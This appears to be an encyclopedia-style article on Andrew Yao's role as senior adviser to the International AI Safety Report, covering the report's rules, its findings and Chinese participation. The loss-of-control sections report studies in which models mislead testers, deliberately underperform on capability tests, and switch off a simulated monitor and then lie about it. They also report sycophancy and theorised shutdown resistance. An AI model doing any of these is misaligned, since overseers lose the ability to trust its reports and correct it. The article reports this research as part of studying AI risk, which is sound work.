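# Andrew Yao as senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report

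## Andrew Yao and the role of a senior adviser

The International AI Safety Report is a series of reviews of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes a chatbot that drafts letters, writes programs and translates poems, but not a program that only plays chess. The series began with an interim report in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. All three list Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, a theoretical computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as a senior adviser, as does a shorter update that Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) wrote between the two full reports.

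The public record contains the rules for that role and very little about what Yao did in it.

### Yao's career

Born in Shanghai in 1946, Yao grew up in Taiwan and earned two doctorates in the United States, in physics at Harvard and in computer science at the University of Illinois. He then taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. He is best known for his work on the limits of computation. He started the field of communication complexity, which the University of Illinois' *Andrew Chi-chih Yao* describes as the study of the least interaction two or more parties need to carry out a computation together. For example, two people who want to know for certain whether their long files are identical must, in the worst case, exchange about as many bits as one file contains. If they accept a tiny chance of error, a short random fingerprint is enough. In cryptography, Yao posed the "millionaires'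 problem" of how two rich people can find out which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him the Turing Award for 2000, computing's highest honour, for contributions to the theory of computation. The citation, reproduced in Tsinghua University's *Princeton University's Andrew Chi Chih Yao Wins* (2001), lists pseudorandom number generation, cryptography and communication complexity among them. The award was not for work on neural networks, the technique behind general-purpose AI.

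In 2004 Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua, where he founded the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. He gave up his US citizenship in 2015. He is now a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and, according to Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, dean of both the institute and the university's College of AI. Tsinghua opened the college on 27 April 2024, less than a month before the interim report came out. Ling's *President Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao* reports a letter in which Xi Jinping praised Yao's two decades of service since returning.

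### The mandate from Bletchley Park

The report originated at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended, among them ministers, company leaders and academics. On the second day the countries present, including China, agreed to support what they then called a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the time. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out that the report would summarise existing research, not produce new material, and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

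Bengio chairs the report because the UK, as host, commissioned him. He had won the Turing Award himself, for 2018, and sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The UK government (2023) also described him as the world's most-cited computer scientist and the founder of Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. The endorsement was international, but the UK kept some practical control over the work because it supplied the secretariat and owns the copyright.

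Under the November statement, "leading AI academics" would support the Chair, and an Expert Advisory Panel of country representatives would advise him. Senior advisers had no separate role until the UK government published the detailed rules three months later.

### Who appoints, drafts, comments and decides

Those rules, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), date from 1 February 2024 and cover both the interim and full versions of the first report. They give the Chair ultimate responsibility and the final decision on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, including its wording.

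The Chair appoints the writing group, the people who draft the text, from a range of backgrounds and fields. The secretariat handles recruitment and may advise on the choice. The Chair also appoints senior advisers to provide "direction, advice, and support to the writing group". No government has to propose or approve these advisers. Both writers and senior advisers are named and credited as contributors.

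Bengio, who made the appointments, already knew Yao. In October 2023, weeks before the Bletchley summit, the two launched the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua (Tsinghua University, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤*, 2026). All three of Bengio's co-founders became senior advisers, so the dialogues are a plausible route to Yao's appointment, though Bengio has not given this reason in his published accounts of the report.

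Unlike senior advisers, members of the Expert Advisory Panel are nominated by governments and international organisations such as the UN, and they advise the Chair rather than the writers. The panel must meet at least twice while each report is being prepared, with the Chair presiding, and it gives feedback on drafts. The secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits. Yao has never held China's seat on the panel, which belongs to Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Under the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on membership, panel members are also to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". The rules place no such duty on senior advisers, so if Yao shared the findings with colleagues or officials in Beijing, he did so by choice.

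Public statements at the time blurred these distinctions. Bengio predicted in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government press release that introduced the panel, that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". Under the rules published the same day, however, their nominees comment on the report but do not write it, which is the writing group's job. The press release also named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration, but the two processes are only partly alike. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas no government or adviser can veto a line of the AI safety report.

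Under its general principles, the report must stay neutral on policy, so the writers could not have followed an adviser's suggestion to call for a treaty or a licensing regime. The report must also set out where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. An adviser's most useful contribution may therefore have been to point out where experts disagreed despite a supposed consensus.

### A disputed sentence on loss of control

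The difference between the two kinds of adviser is easiest to see when they disagree with a draft. Loss of control is a hypothetical situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Suppose a draft contains the sentence "Experts consider loss of control unlikely in the next ten years", and one panel member and one senior adviser both find it too reassuring.

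The panel member raises the objection at a meeting or in comments on the draft. The Chair and the secretariat then try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. Suppose the Chair keeps the disputed sentence. The panel then receives a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have the differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix, so readers can learn that somebody objected and to what. The interim report included one such dissent.

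The senior adviser takes the same objection to the writers. This may well be the stronger position, since advice at the drafting stage can change a sentence before any government's nominee has read it, and a mid-career writer might hesitate to overrule a Turing Award winner. The writers could also compromise by adding that some researchers expect the danger sooner. But if they and the Chair keep the sentence as it stands, the adviser has no further recourse under the rules, which don't offer senior advisers a footnote. The adviser can then only decline the credit or disagree publicly elsewhere.

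Yao's influence on the report is hard to trace, mainly because the published text does not show which objections senior advisers raised or who raised them. Readers cannot tell from the text whether an adviser reshaped a chapter or never read the draft.

### The later description

The second full report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes the role differently. Outside specialists first review early drafts. The Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society then review a consolidated draft. The writers and the Chair consider the feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate".

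The 2024 wording suggests that senior advisers help to steer the drafting, while the 2026 wording suggests that they read a nearly complete text and send comments. This difference is not enough to conclude that Bengio demoted them in the meantime. The 2024 text is a plan that officials wrote before the work had properly begun, and the 2026 text is a short summary for readers of the finished report. Both could describe the same practice, since an adviser who reviews a consolidated draft may also have talked to the writers months earlier.

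It is also unclear which rules applied by then. The 2024 document covered only the first report, and its drafters intended to review and update it before any further report. The document is hosted on the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), whose change log up to July 2025 lists a new list of panel members but no new principles.

The two descriptions also differ on who decides the content, though in neither is it the senior advisers. In 2024, the Chair alone made the final decision. In both full reports, the experts writing under the Chair's leadership jointly had full discretion over the content.

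The 2026 edition also lists two "Advisers to the Chair", Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, whose role was separate from Yao's despite the similar title. They had led the writing and the science of the January 2025 report, and they helped to plan the new edition between February and July 2025.

### What the listing establishes

Each full report carries a disclaimer. According to the January 2025 disclaimer, the report "does not represent the views of" the Chair, any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or any supporting government. The 2026 version adds the word "necessarily", which allows for a contributor agreeing with the text. Under either wording, readers cannot attribute a finding to Yao just because it appears in the report.

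The disclaimer is meant to stop readers from treating a synthesis of other people's research as a statement that every contributor endorses. It does not mean that the contributors rejected their own work, and it covers even Bengio, who had the final say on the wording. The senior advisers in both full reports include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned repeatedly that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is better understood as a normal technology. No single paragraph on loss of control could state the views of both. The contributors to the January 2025 report wrote jointly that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

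Yao was one of 26 senior advisers to the interim report, one of 32 in January 2025 and one of 24 in February 2026, so he stayed while others left. His repeated listing is good evidence that Bengio wanted him as an adviser and continued to want him. We can also reasonably infer that Yao was willing each time to have his name and his university's attached to a British-run project on AI risk. The listing is not evidence that he endorsed any particular sentence, or that he spoke for Tsinghua, for Chinese computer scientists or for the Chinese government.

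The January 2025 list of advisers also doesn't show how much Yao did. It gives only his name and institute, with no dates, chapters or tasks. For two other advisers, Pascale Fung and Olubayo Adekanmbi, it adds that they contributed before taking up new roles, Fung's at Meta.

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post on the interim report, Bengio credited the senior advisers with "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds". In the foreword to the January 2025 report, he thanked them, the writers and the panel for their expertise and collaborative attitude. He did not describe how the advising worked. The 2024 rules set a minimum number of meetings for the panel but none for the senior advisers, and do not mention hours or pay. None of these documents records a meeting Yao attended, a written comment he sent, the time he gave or a fee he received.

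## The interim report of May 2024

The UK government published the interim report on 17 May 2024, the week before ministers met at a second AI summit in Seoul. Its full title was *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Bengio dated the start of the work to the Bletchley Park summit, about six months earlier, although the detailed rules had existed for only three and a half months.

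### Six months of work without the companies

The 75 experts who contributed to the interim report included 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel, 16 writers and 26 senior advisers, one of whom was Yao. The panel helped shape the report's scope at the start.

Bengio took no input from private-sector representatives, to avoid conflicts of interest. In a note at the end of the report, he acknowledged that companies had driven most of the recent advances and did much of the research on measuring and reducing risk. The writers still cited that research, and they put an asterisk beside sources that came from AI companies. Japan's member of the panel, however, was Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group.

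In the same note, Bengio said he wanted the next report to cover more of the literature, to be more explicit about how far a study's methods supported its conclusions, and to give shorter and more nuanced assessments. He also wanted more space for the environmental effects of AI and for the "AI divide" that keeps people in poorer countries from sharing its benefits. He invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence, having heard from only a few civil society groups.

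Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. They also noted that the UK had set the procedures alone, that most of the participating countries were rich, and that the writers could not use classified or proprietary data. The lack of proprietary data matters most for the findings on dangerous capabilities, because developers often know things about their newest models that they have not published. One co-author of the paper, Kwan Yee Ng, had belonged to the interim report's writing group, so the assessment was not wholly independent.

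### Three classes of risk

The interim report grouped the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept this scheme in the latest edition.

Malicious use covers intentional harm. For example, a fraudster might use AI to copy a person's voice and phone that person's parents to ask for money. The category also includes cyberattacks and biological weapons.

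Malfunctions cause harm that no user intended. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and some lawyers began to use it in their work. It gave them inaccurate legal citations, and they suffered severe professional consequences. Other researchers later found that GPT-4's percentile fell substantially when they changed the test conditions or compared it only with first-time candidates who had passed. The interim report also classes loss of control as a malfunction.

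Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society. If many banks or hospitals depend on the same few models, for example, a single bug could disrupt all of them at once. These risks also include unemployment, pollution, and the loss of privacy.

### The findings of 2024

The report's conclusions on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control describe the systems of early 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Later editions revised those conclusions.

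The interim report found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks, though it could already carry out simple ones. In one set-up the report described, a novice hacker gives a model security textbooks and directs it to a target website. The model tries different attacks until one works, then sends the hacker the details. This succeeded against highly insecure sites, but models failed at tasks with many steps, which require planning further ahead. The report also predicted that AI would help defenders find and repair flaws faster, but installing a repair across many systems takes time, during which attackers can still get in.

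The interim report found no strong evidence that the AI models of the time gave malicious people "uplift" with biological weapons, meaning that they could do more with AI than with the internet alone. This was partly because researchers had done so little work on the question. The few studies had mixed results and tested only whether AI helped people to obtain information. Making and using a biological weapon also involves producing the agent, turning it into a weapon and delivering it, all of which has historically required practical skill. No study had yet tested whether AI helped with the laboratory work. The report therefore considered future large-scale threats hard to rule out. It did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, for lack of research.

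Experts broadly agreed that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control because they were not capable enough, but they disagreed about future systems. Some found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. There was no agreed method for estimating the probability, so the writers could report these opinions but not settle the disagreement.

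Part of the case for concern comes from mathematical models of idealised AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with little human oversight. An agent can usually achieve its goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so in these models many sufficiently good planners resist human interference, whatever their goals. But most of the models assume a goal chosen at random, whereas developers have a good deal of influence over the goals of real systems.

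The evidence from real systems was weaker. Chatbots had learned to shift their stated opinions towards those of the user, because users rewarded agreement. This behaviour met the training objective in a way developers did not want, but it is much less serious than resisting shutdown. The interim report added that even an irreversible loss of control need not be a catastrophe, since computer viruses have long spread irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

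### Why the experts disagreed

Much of the disagreement about future risks came from different expectations about the speed of progress. Developers had improved their models mostly by "scaling", or training them with more computing power ("compute") and more data. The report estimated that the compute used to train a leading model was growing about 4 times a year and the amount of training data about 2.5 times. The data figure is rougher, since the report elsewhere gives tenfold growth every three years, or about 2.2 times a year. Better algorithms were also making each unit of compute 1.5 to 3 times more effective every year.

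The interim report projected that, if these trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times as much compute as the largest model published in 2023. Fourfold growth a year for three years gives 64 times, within that range. Training methods would also be 3 to 20 times more efficient. Multiplying the two ranges gives the equivalent of 120 to 2,000 times as much compute at 2023 levels of efficiency.

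The writers warned that shortages of data, chips, money or electricity could slow this growth. Even researchers who expected it to continue could disagree about how much it would achieve. Some thought that scaling had already brought real advances in reasoning. They expected that much more compute, perhaps with a few moderate innovations, would allow AI to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. They could cite "scaling laws", the observation that models get better at predicting the next word, by a predictable amount, as they grow larger and train on more data.

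Sceptics replied that better prediction does not amount to understanding. They thought the systems lacked common sense and any grasp of cause and effect, and that more compute would not fix this. As an example, the writers noted that a model that has learned from its training data that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany may be unable to answer the question "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" If the sceptics were right, further progress would depend on conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and hard to predict, and human-level AI could be many years away.

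The experts also differed over how society would respond. Two researchers who both expected very capable agents within ten years might still disagree about loss of control. One might expect governments and companies to develop adequate safeguards in time, while the other might expect competition to push companies into handing decisions to the agents before the safeguards were ready. The report could do little to narrow this disagreement, because policy was outside its mandate and the writers did not examine how regulation might affect the pace of development.

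### The Irish dissent

Ciarán Seoighe, deputy director general of Science Foundation Ireland, was the only panel member to put a differing view on record. He found the report's general tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report described the future of AI as open, but he feared that its language would suggest the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would therefore take the report less seriously.

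In a second note, Seoighe asked for future editions to cover the effects of AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and the range of regulatory approaches. He also wanted them to cover human rights impact assessments done before a system is built or deployed, and called their absence a significant omission.

A month earlier, Seoighe had supported the project in a Business Post interview, *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*. His complaint about tone was partly about the assignment, since the writers had set out to identify risks and did not attempt a full assessment of benefits. They still mentioned possible benefits repeatedly, including greater prosperity and advances in education, medicine and scientific research. They also wrote that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" and that very positive and very negative outcomes were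 both possible. But Seoighe's worry about the overall impression was reasonable, because the report has a long chapter on risks and none of similar length on benefits.

He later seemed content on both points. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), an interview about the full report, he said the report was meant to examine what could go wrong, and he credited the team with addressing Ireland's human rights objections in later versions.

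### Yao's comment

Yao's only known public comment on the interim report is in *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK government's press release for the report's publication. It reads in full: "A timely and authoritative account on the vital issue of AI safety." It is the shortest of the contributors' comments and appears directly after Bengio's statement, ahead of those from twelve others, six of them senior advisers.

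The comments are all favourable, as one would expect in a press release, but several show what the contributors cared about. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser from Stanford, called for democratic governance of AI and for action on present harms such as bias and disinformation. John McDermid, a senior adviser from York, thought the report would be particularly relevant to people who wanted to apply the precautionary principle. Bronwyn Fox, Australia's panel member, hoped future reports would include more First Nations voices. Yi Zeng, China's panel member, was pleased that the report had incorporated his major suggestions. He also doubted that anyone could prevent all the risks it discussed.

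Yao's sentence shows that he considered AI safety a vital issue and was willing to praise the report in public. We can't tell from it whether he expected scaling to bring rapid progress, how likely he thought loss of control was, or whether he shared Seoighe's worry about tone. He called the report "authoritative", but a researcher could have used that word whether they found loss of control likely or implausible, because the report mostly set out the competing views on disputed questions.

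Three days later, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), with Yao as third author. The paper took much firmer positions on loss of control, so the brevity of Yao's comment doesn't mean he had no opinion.

In the press release, Yejin Choi, a member of the writing group, described the report as "vetted by a diverse group of senior advisors". This suggests that the advisers as a group checked the text before publication, though Choi did not say which of them had read which parts or what they had changed.

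## The full report of January 2025 and how its findings have held up

The UK government published the first full report on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, promoted the report as the coming "global handbook on AI safety" and credited 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries". But Bengio counted 96 experts, and governments had nominated only the panel members.

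### More advisers and outside reviewers

The enlarged group of senior advisers now included Hinton and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu alongside Yao.

Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report, but 14 of them, one Chinese, reviewed the full report, as did 19 civil society organisations. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI did not join them until the 2026 edition, although some of the most important evidence in the full report came from its models.

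The full report added sections on the environment and the "AI divide", as Bengio had promised. It also added one on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer who finds a dangerous flaw in such a model after release can't recall the copies.

### Established harms and emerging risks

Bengio kept the interim report's three classes of risk but separated well-established harms from risks for which evidence was still emerging. The established harms included scams, sexual images made without the subject's consent, child sexual abuse material, biased or unreliable answers, and privacy violations. Developers had techniques against all of these, but no combination fully solved any of them. Researchers had also found more subtle bias, such as language models responding differently to African American English than to standard American English.

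The emerging risks were large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control. Some experts thought these were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within a few years.

The evidence on jobs shows why they could disagree so widely. One study estimated that general-purpose AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, but that includes workers who become more productive as well as those who are dismissed. Another found that writers on an online labour platform earned 5.2% less per month four months after ChatGPT's release, but this is little evidence about employment as a whole.

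### Why testing gave limited reassurance

Developers test a model mainly through "spot checks", observing what it does in a set of chosen situations. A general-purpose model has more uses than testers can try, and people may use it in ways nobody foresaw. The results can also mislead in either direction. A model may score too high on a hacking test because its training data contained the solutions, or too low because the test counts a near miss as a failure when a human attacker could easily have completed the last step.

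Examining a model's internal workings was not yet an alternative. Developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line as they would with ordinary software, and training produces a vast collection of numbers that even they largely cannot interpret. Methods for explaining why a model gave a particular answer were improving, but the report described them as still "severely limited".

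In one experiment, training a model on human approval made its summaries more convincing but less accurate. People rated the summaries under time pressure, and some contained fake quotations that the raters took for real ones.

### The evidence dilemma

These limits lead to what Bengio called the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early, on weak evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, it may arrive too late to prevent harm.

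The report's example is cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year as use of general-purpose AI grew. A head teacher who redesigned every assignment beforehand would have acted on little more than a guess, while waiting for good data would have meant a year of marking AI-written essays. A school can recover from that, but the same delay could do far more harm if the risk were an engineered disease.

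Companies and governments were trying to ease the dilemma in two ways, both of which depend on the same imperfect tests. Some committed in advance to specific safeguards if a test revealed a dangerous capability. Others required developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

Competition may also discourage careful testing. A leading model costs a great deal to train (about $40 million for GPT-4, by one estimate) but only a few cents per query to run, so the company that gets ahead can serve a large market cheaply. This rewards developers for cutting corners on safety to release first. But an unsafe product can ruin a company's reputation, and the International AI Safety Report acknowledged that nobody had directly studied investment in safety in the AI market.

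### The late note on o3

The writers stopped considering new evidence on 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note at the front of the report saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had recently thought out of reach.

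Bengio was most interested in how o3 had improved. Until then, developers had relied mainly on scaling up training. With "inference scaling", they also let a finished model use more computing power on each problem, for example to work through intermediate steps before answering. This is expensive, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model that the cost could fall. Bengio concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and he asked readers to consider this when reading the risk assessments. He also noted that no information was publicly available yet on how o3 performed outside tests.

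The note illustrated the evidence dilemma, since the report was partly out of date before it was published. Bengio responded by publishing two shorter "key updates" between the full reports, and both list Yao as a senior adviser. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out in October and confirmed Bengio's reading of o3. Step-by-step reasoning had driven most of the year's biggest gains. The best models' score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, had risen from under 5% for models of early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. Several models had also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

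The second update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, followed in November and dealt with safeguards rather than new risks.

### Cyberattacks

The interim report of May 2024 found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks. By January 2025, Bengio was reporting that AI could handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity. Google's Big Sleep system had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, which allowed the flaw to be fixed. State-sponsored hackers were reportedly using AI for supporting work, such as translating technical papers and correcting scripts. But in one set of hacking challenges, models working without guidance solved none that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

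The evidence then moved from tests to real attacks. The October update reported that state-linked and criminal groups were using AI to analyse known flaws and write hacking tools. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues described an intrusion in which, according to the model's developer, AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only at critical decisions. There were still no reports of an attack carried out entirely by AI. Performance was also uneven. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but failed every challenge in a professional one.

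The International AI Safety Report 2026 is careful about cause and effect. Much of its evidence came from AI companies and security firms, and a rise in recorded attacks might partly reflect better detection.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on such attacks, became more definite in November 2026. On 3 November, its chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was helping to uncover software flaws in record numbers, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap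 open models with software that security professionals had built to test their own defences, and the agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

That last detail supports one of the January 2025 report's more specific warnings. Bengio had expected a dangerous transition period in which AI would help attackers find flaws in old software faster than organisations could repair them. Hospitals and electricity networks were particularly exposed because they are slow to change their systems. This warning has held up better than the report's assessment of what AI could do, which was soon too low.

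The NCSC raised its assessment again on 1 December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find, which makes the result more worrying than success in an ordinary hacking contest, where every puzzle has a solution.

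### Biological weapons

The interim report had found no strong evidence that AI gave malicious people more help with biological weapons than the internet did. That had changed by January 2025, mostly because of one model, OpenAI's o1. In 72% of cases, expert evaluators preferred o1's plans for producing biological threats to plans by people with a relevant PhD and internet access. OpenAI raised its assessment of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

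Bengio gave several reasons for caution about this result. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices. The model's laboratory instructions sometimes left out crucial safety information, such as a warning that a step would produce something explosive. As in 2024, nobody had published a test of how well novices did laboratory work with AI instructions.

During 2025, three companies added stronger protections without waiting for such a test. Anthropic did so when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold. OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after its tests showed an early warning sign. The October update stressed that these were precautions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had definitive evidence that its models could give a novice meaningful help.

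Some evidence did support caution. In one study cited in the 2026 edition, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts tested at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures, which takes practical knowledge that people normally gain only by working in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues also cited a company study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies of this kind had found small effects or none, but they used few participants and older models.

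Hong and colleagues (2026) then supplied the missing laboratory test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial came out in February 2026, too late for that year's edition of the report, which covered evidence published before December 2025.

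This is the best evidence here on the question that the January 2025 report left open, and it supports the view that practical skill was the main barrier. It does not show that the companies were wrong to add safeguards, because they had to decide before the result existed, and a trial with novices cannot show how much AI helps a trained biologist. Developers have also since released more capable models than the ones tested.

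In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. They also found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Even if a company restricts its own model, a similarly capable model without those restrictions can therefore become available to everyone within months.

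### Loss of control

The January 2025 report repeated the interim report's consensus that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. Experts still disagreed about whether one would occur in the next several years, with their assessments ranging from implausible to likely.

Bengio explained the disagreement by separating two questions. One is whether AI will gain the abilities it would need to escape control, such as deceiving people, hacking, or copying itself. The other is whether it would use them. A person could instruct it to, or it could acquire a harmful goal by accident in training.

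The report gave a simple example of such an accident. Researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game, but during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a different goal from the one they intended, and nothing in its earlier behaviour had revealed this.

A more capable AI system might learn to hide unwanted behaviour instead of stopping it. The report compared this to a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off only while its owner is at home. In early 2025 this was mostly a theoretical worry. There was little evidence about how likely such behaviour was in practice, although one research organisation had concluded that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", meaning pursuing a goal by evading human oversight.

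In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues added evidence from experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and gave answers that misled the testers about their abilities. The 2026 edition added cases in which some models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. In other cases, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it.

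Almost all of this happened in laboratories, often in situations that researchers had designed to provoke it. Because an instruction to succeed at all costs encourages extreme behaviour, the experiment shows that a model can disable its monitoring but not that it tends to do so. Bengio and colleagues still concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control. AI agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably copy themselves to new computers because they failed steps such as identity checks.

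The conclusion of January 2025 therefore survived, but the reasons for trusting it became weaker. It depends on tests of what models can do, and models had become better at recognising those tests. It also dates quickly, because the length of task that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a rate that would more than triple it in a year. The AI Security Institute's result of December 2026 shows progress in hacking, one of the abilities that could help a system escape control. It does not show that a model would use that ability against the people running it.

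### Company evidence and a narrower scope

Pouget and colleagues had criticised the interim report because its writers could not use classified or proprietary data. The full report had the same weakness. Its most striking finding on biology came from OpenAI's tests of its own model, and some details of those tests were not public. Much of the other relevant research was secret for security reasons.

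Bengio only partly answered this concern. The writers continued to mark company sources with an asterisk, acknowledged that not all their sources were peer-reviewed, and listed the signs of quality they had looked for. They also warned that commercial interests could bias companies' findings about their own systems. These disclosures help readers see where the evidence is weakest but don't let them check it.

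The scope can also be criticized. The January 2025 report left out military uses of AI and AI built for a single task, such as sorting job applications. The 2026 edition is narrower, covering only "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer treats bias, environmental damage, privacy or copyright as separate subjects, but it still covers fraud and unreliable answers, and it adds a section on whether relying on AI weakens people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

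Bengio explained the change by saying that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel on AI, could cover the wider effects. This division of labour is sensible if the other bodies do the work. But a minister who reads only the 2026 edition will find no section on bias, which the previous report had described as a well-established harm with growing evidence.

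Yao remained a senior adviser through this change. Bengio wrote that he had narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation" but did not name the people he consulted, so it is not known whether Yao was one of them or what he thought of the decision.

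## How Yao's participation connected the report to Chinese scientific opinion

Four of the 96 experts who contributed to the January 2025 report worked at institutions in mainland China. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua were senior advisers, and Yi Zeng was the Chinese government's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, belonged to the writing group. A Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, was among the outside reviewers.

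### The Chinese participants

If anyone was supposed to bring the findings to Beijing, it was Zeng, because panel members are expected to promote the report in their own countries. The UK government's rules give senior advisers such as Yao duties only towards the writers. Zeng studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American advocacy group, quotes him telling the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction.

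Zhang was president of the search company Baidu before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Both Chinese senior advisers therefore came from Tsinghua.

Ng was the only one of the four who helped draft the text, working on the interim report and both full reports. Her work is largely diplomatic. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, she manages Concordia AI's dealings with the UN, the AI summits and "Track II" dialogues, in which experts from different countries talk without officially speaking for their governments. She also publishes research on AI safety in China.

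Zhipu.ai, a developer of large language models, was the only Chinese company to sign a set of international safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It is missing from the 2026 edition's list of reviewers. The number of companies on the list rose from 14 to 18, but none of the 18 is from mainland China. This gap matters because Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open-weight models, and the 2026 edition has a section on the risks of such models.

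The writing group for the 2026 edition gained a specialist on China, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He can explain Chinese debates to the other writers, but he does not take part in them as a Chinese researcher would.

The governments on the panel also changed. The 2026 list includes China but not the United States, although a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce was still on Bengio's panel in July 2025. The edition still drew on American expertise, since many of its writers came from American universities. China had a government nominee on the panel but only one writer.

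### Ties that preceded the report

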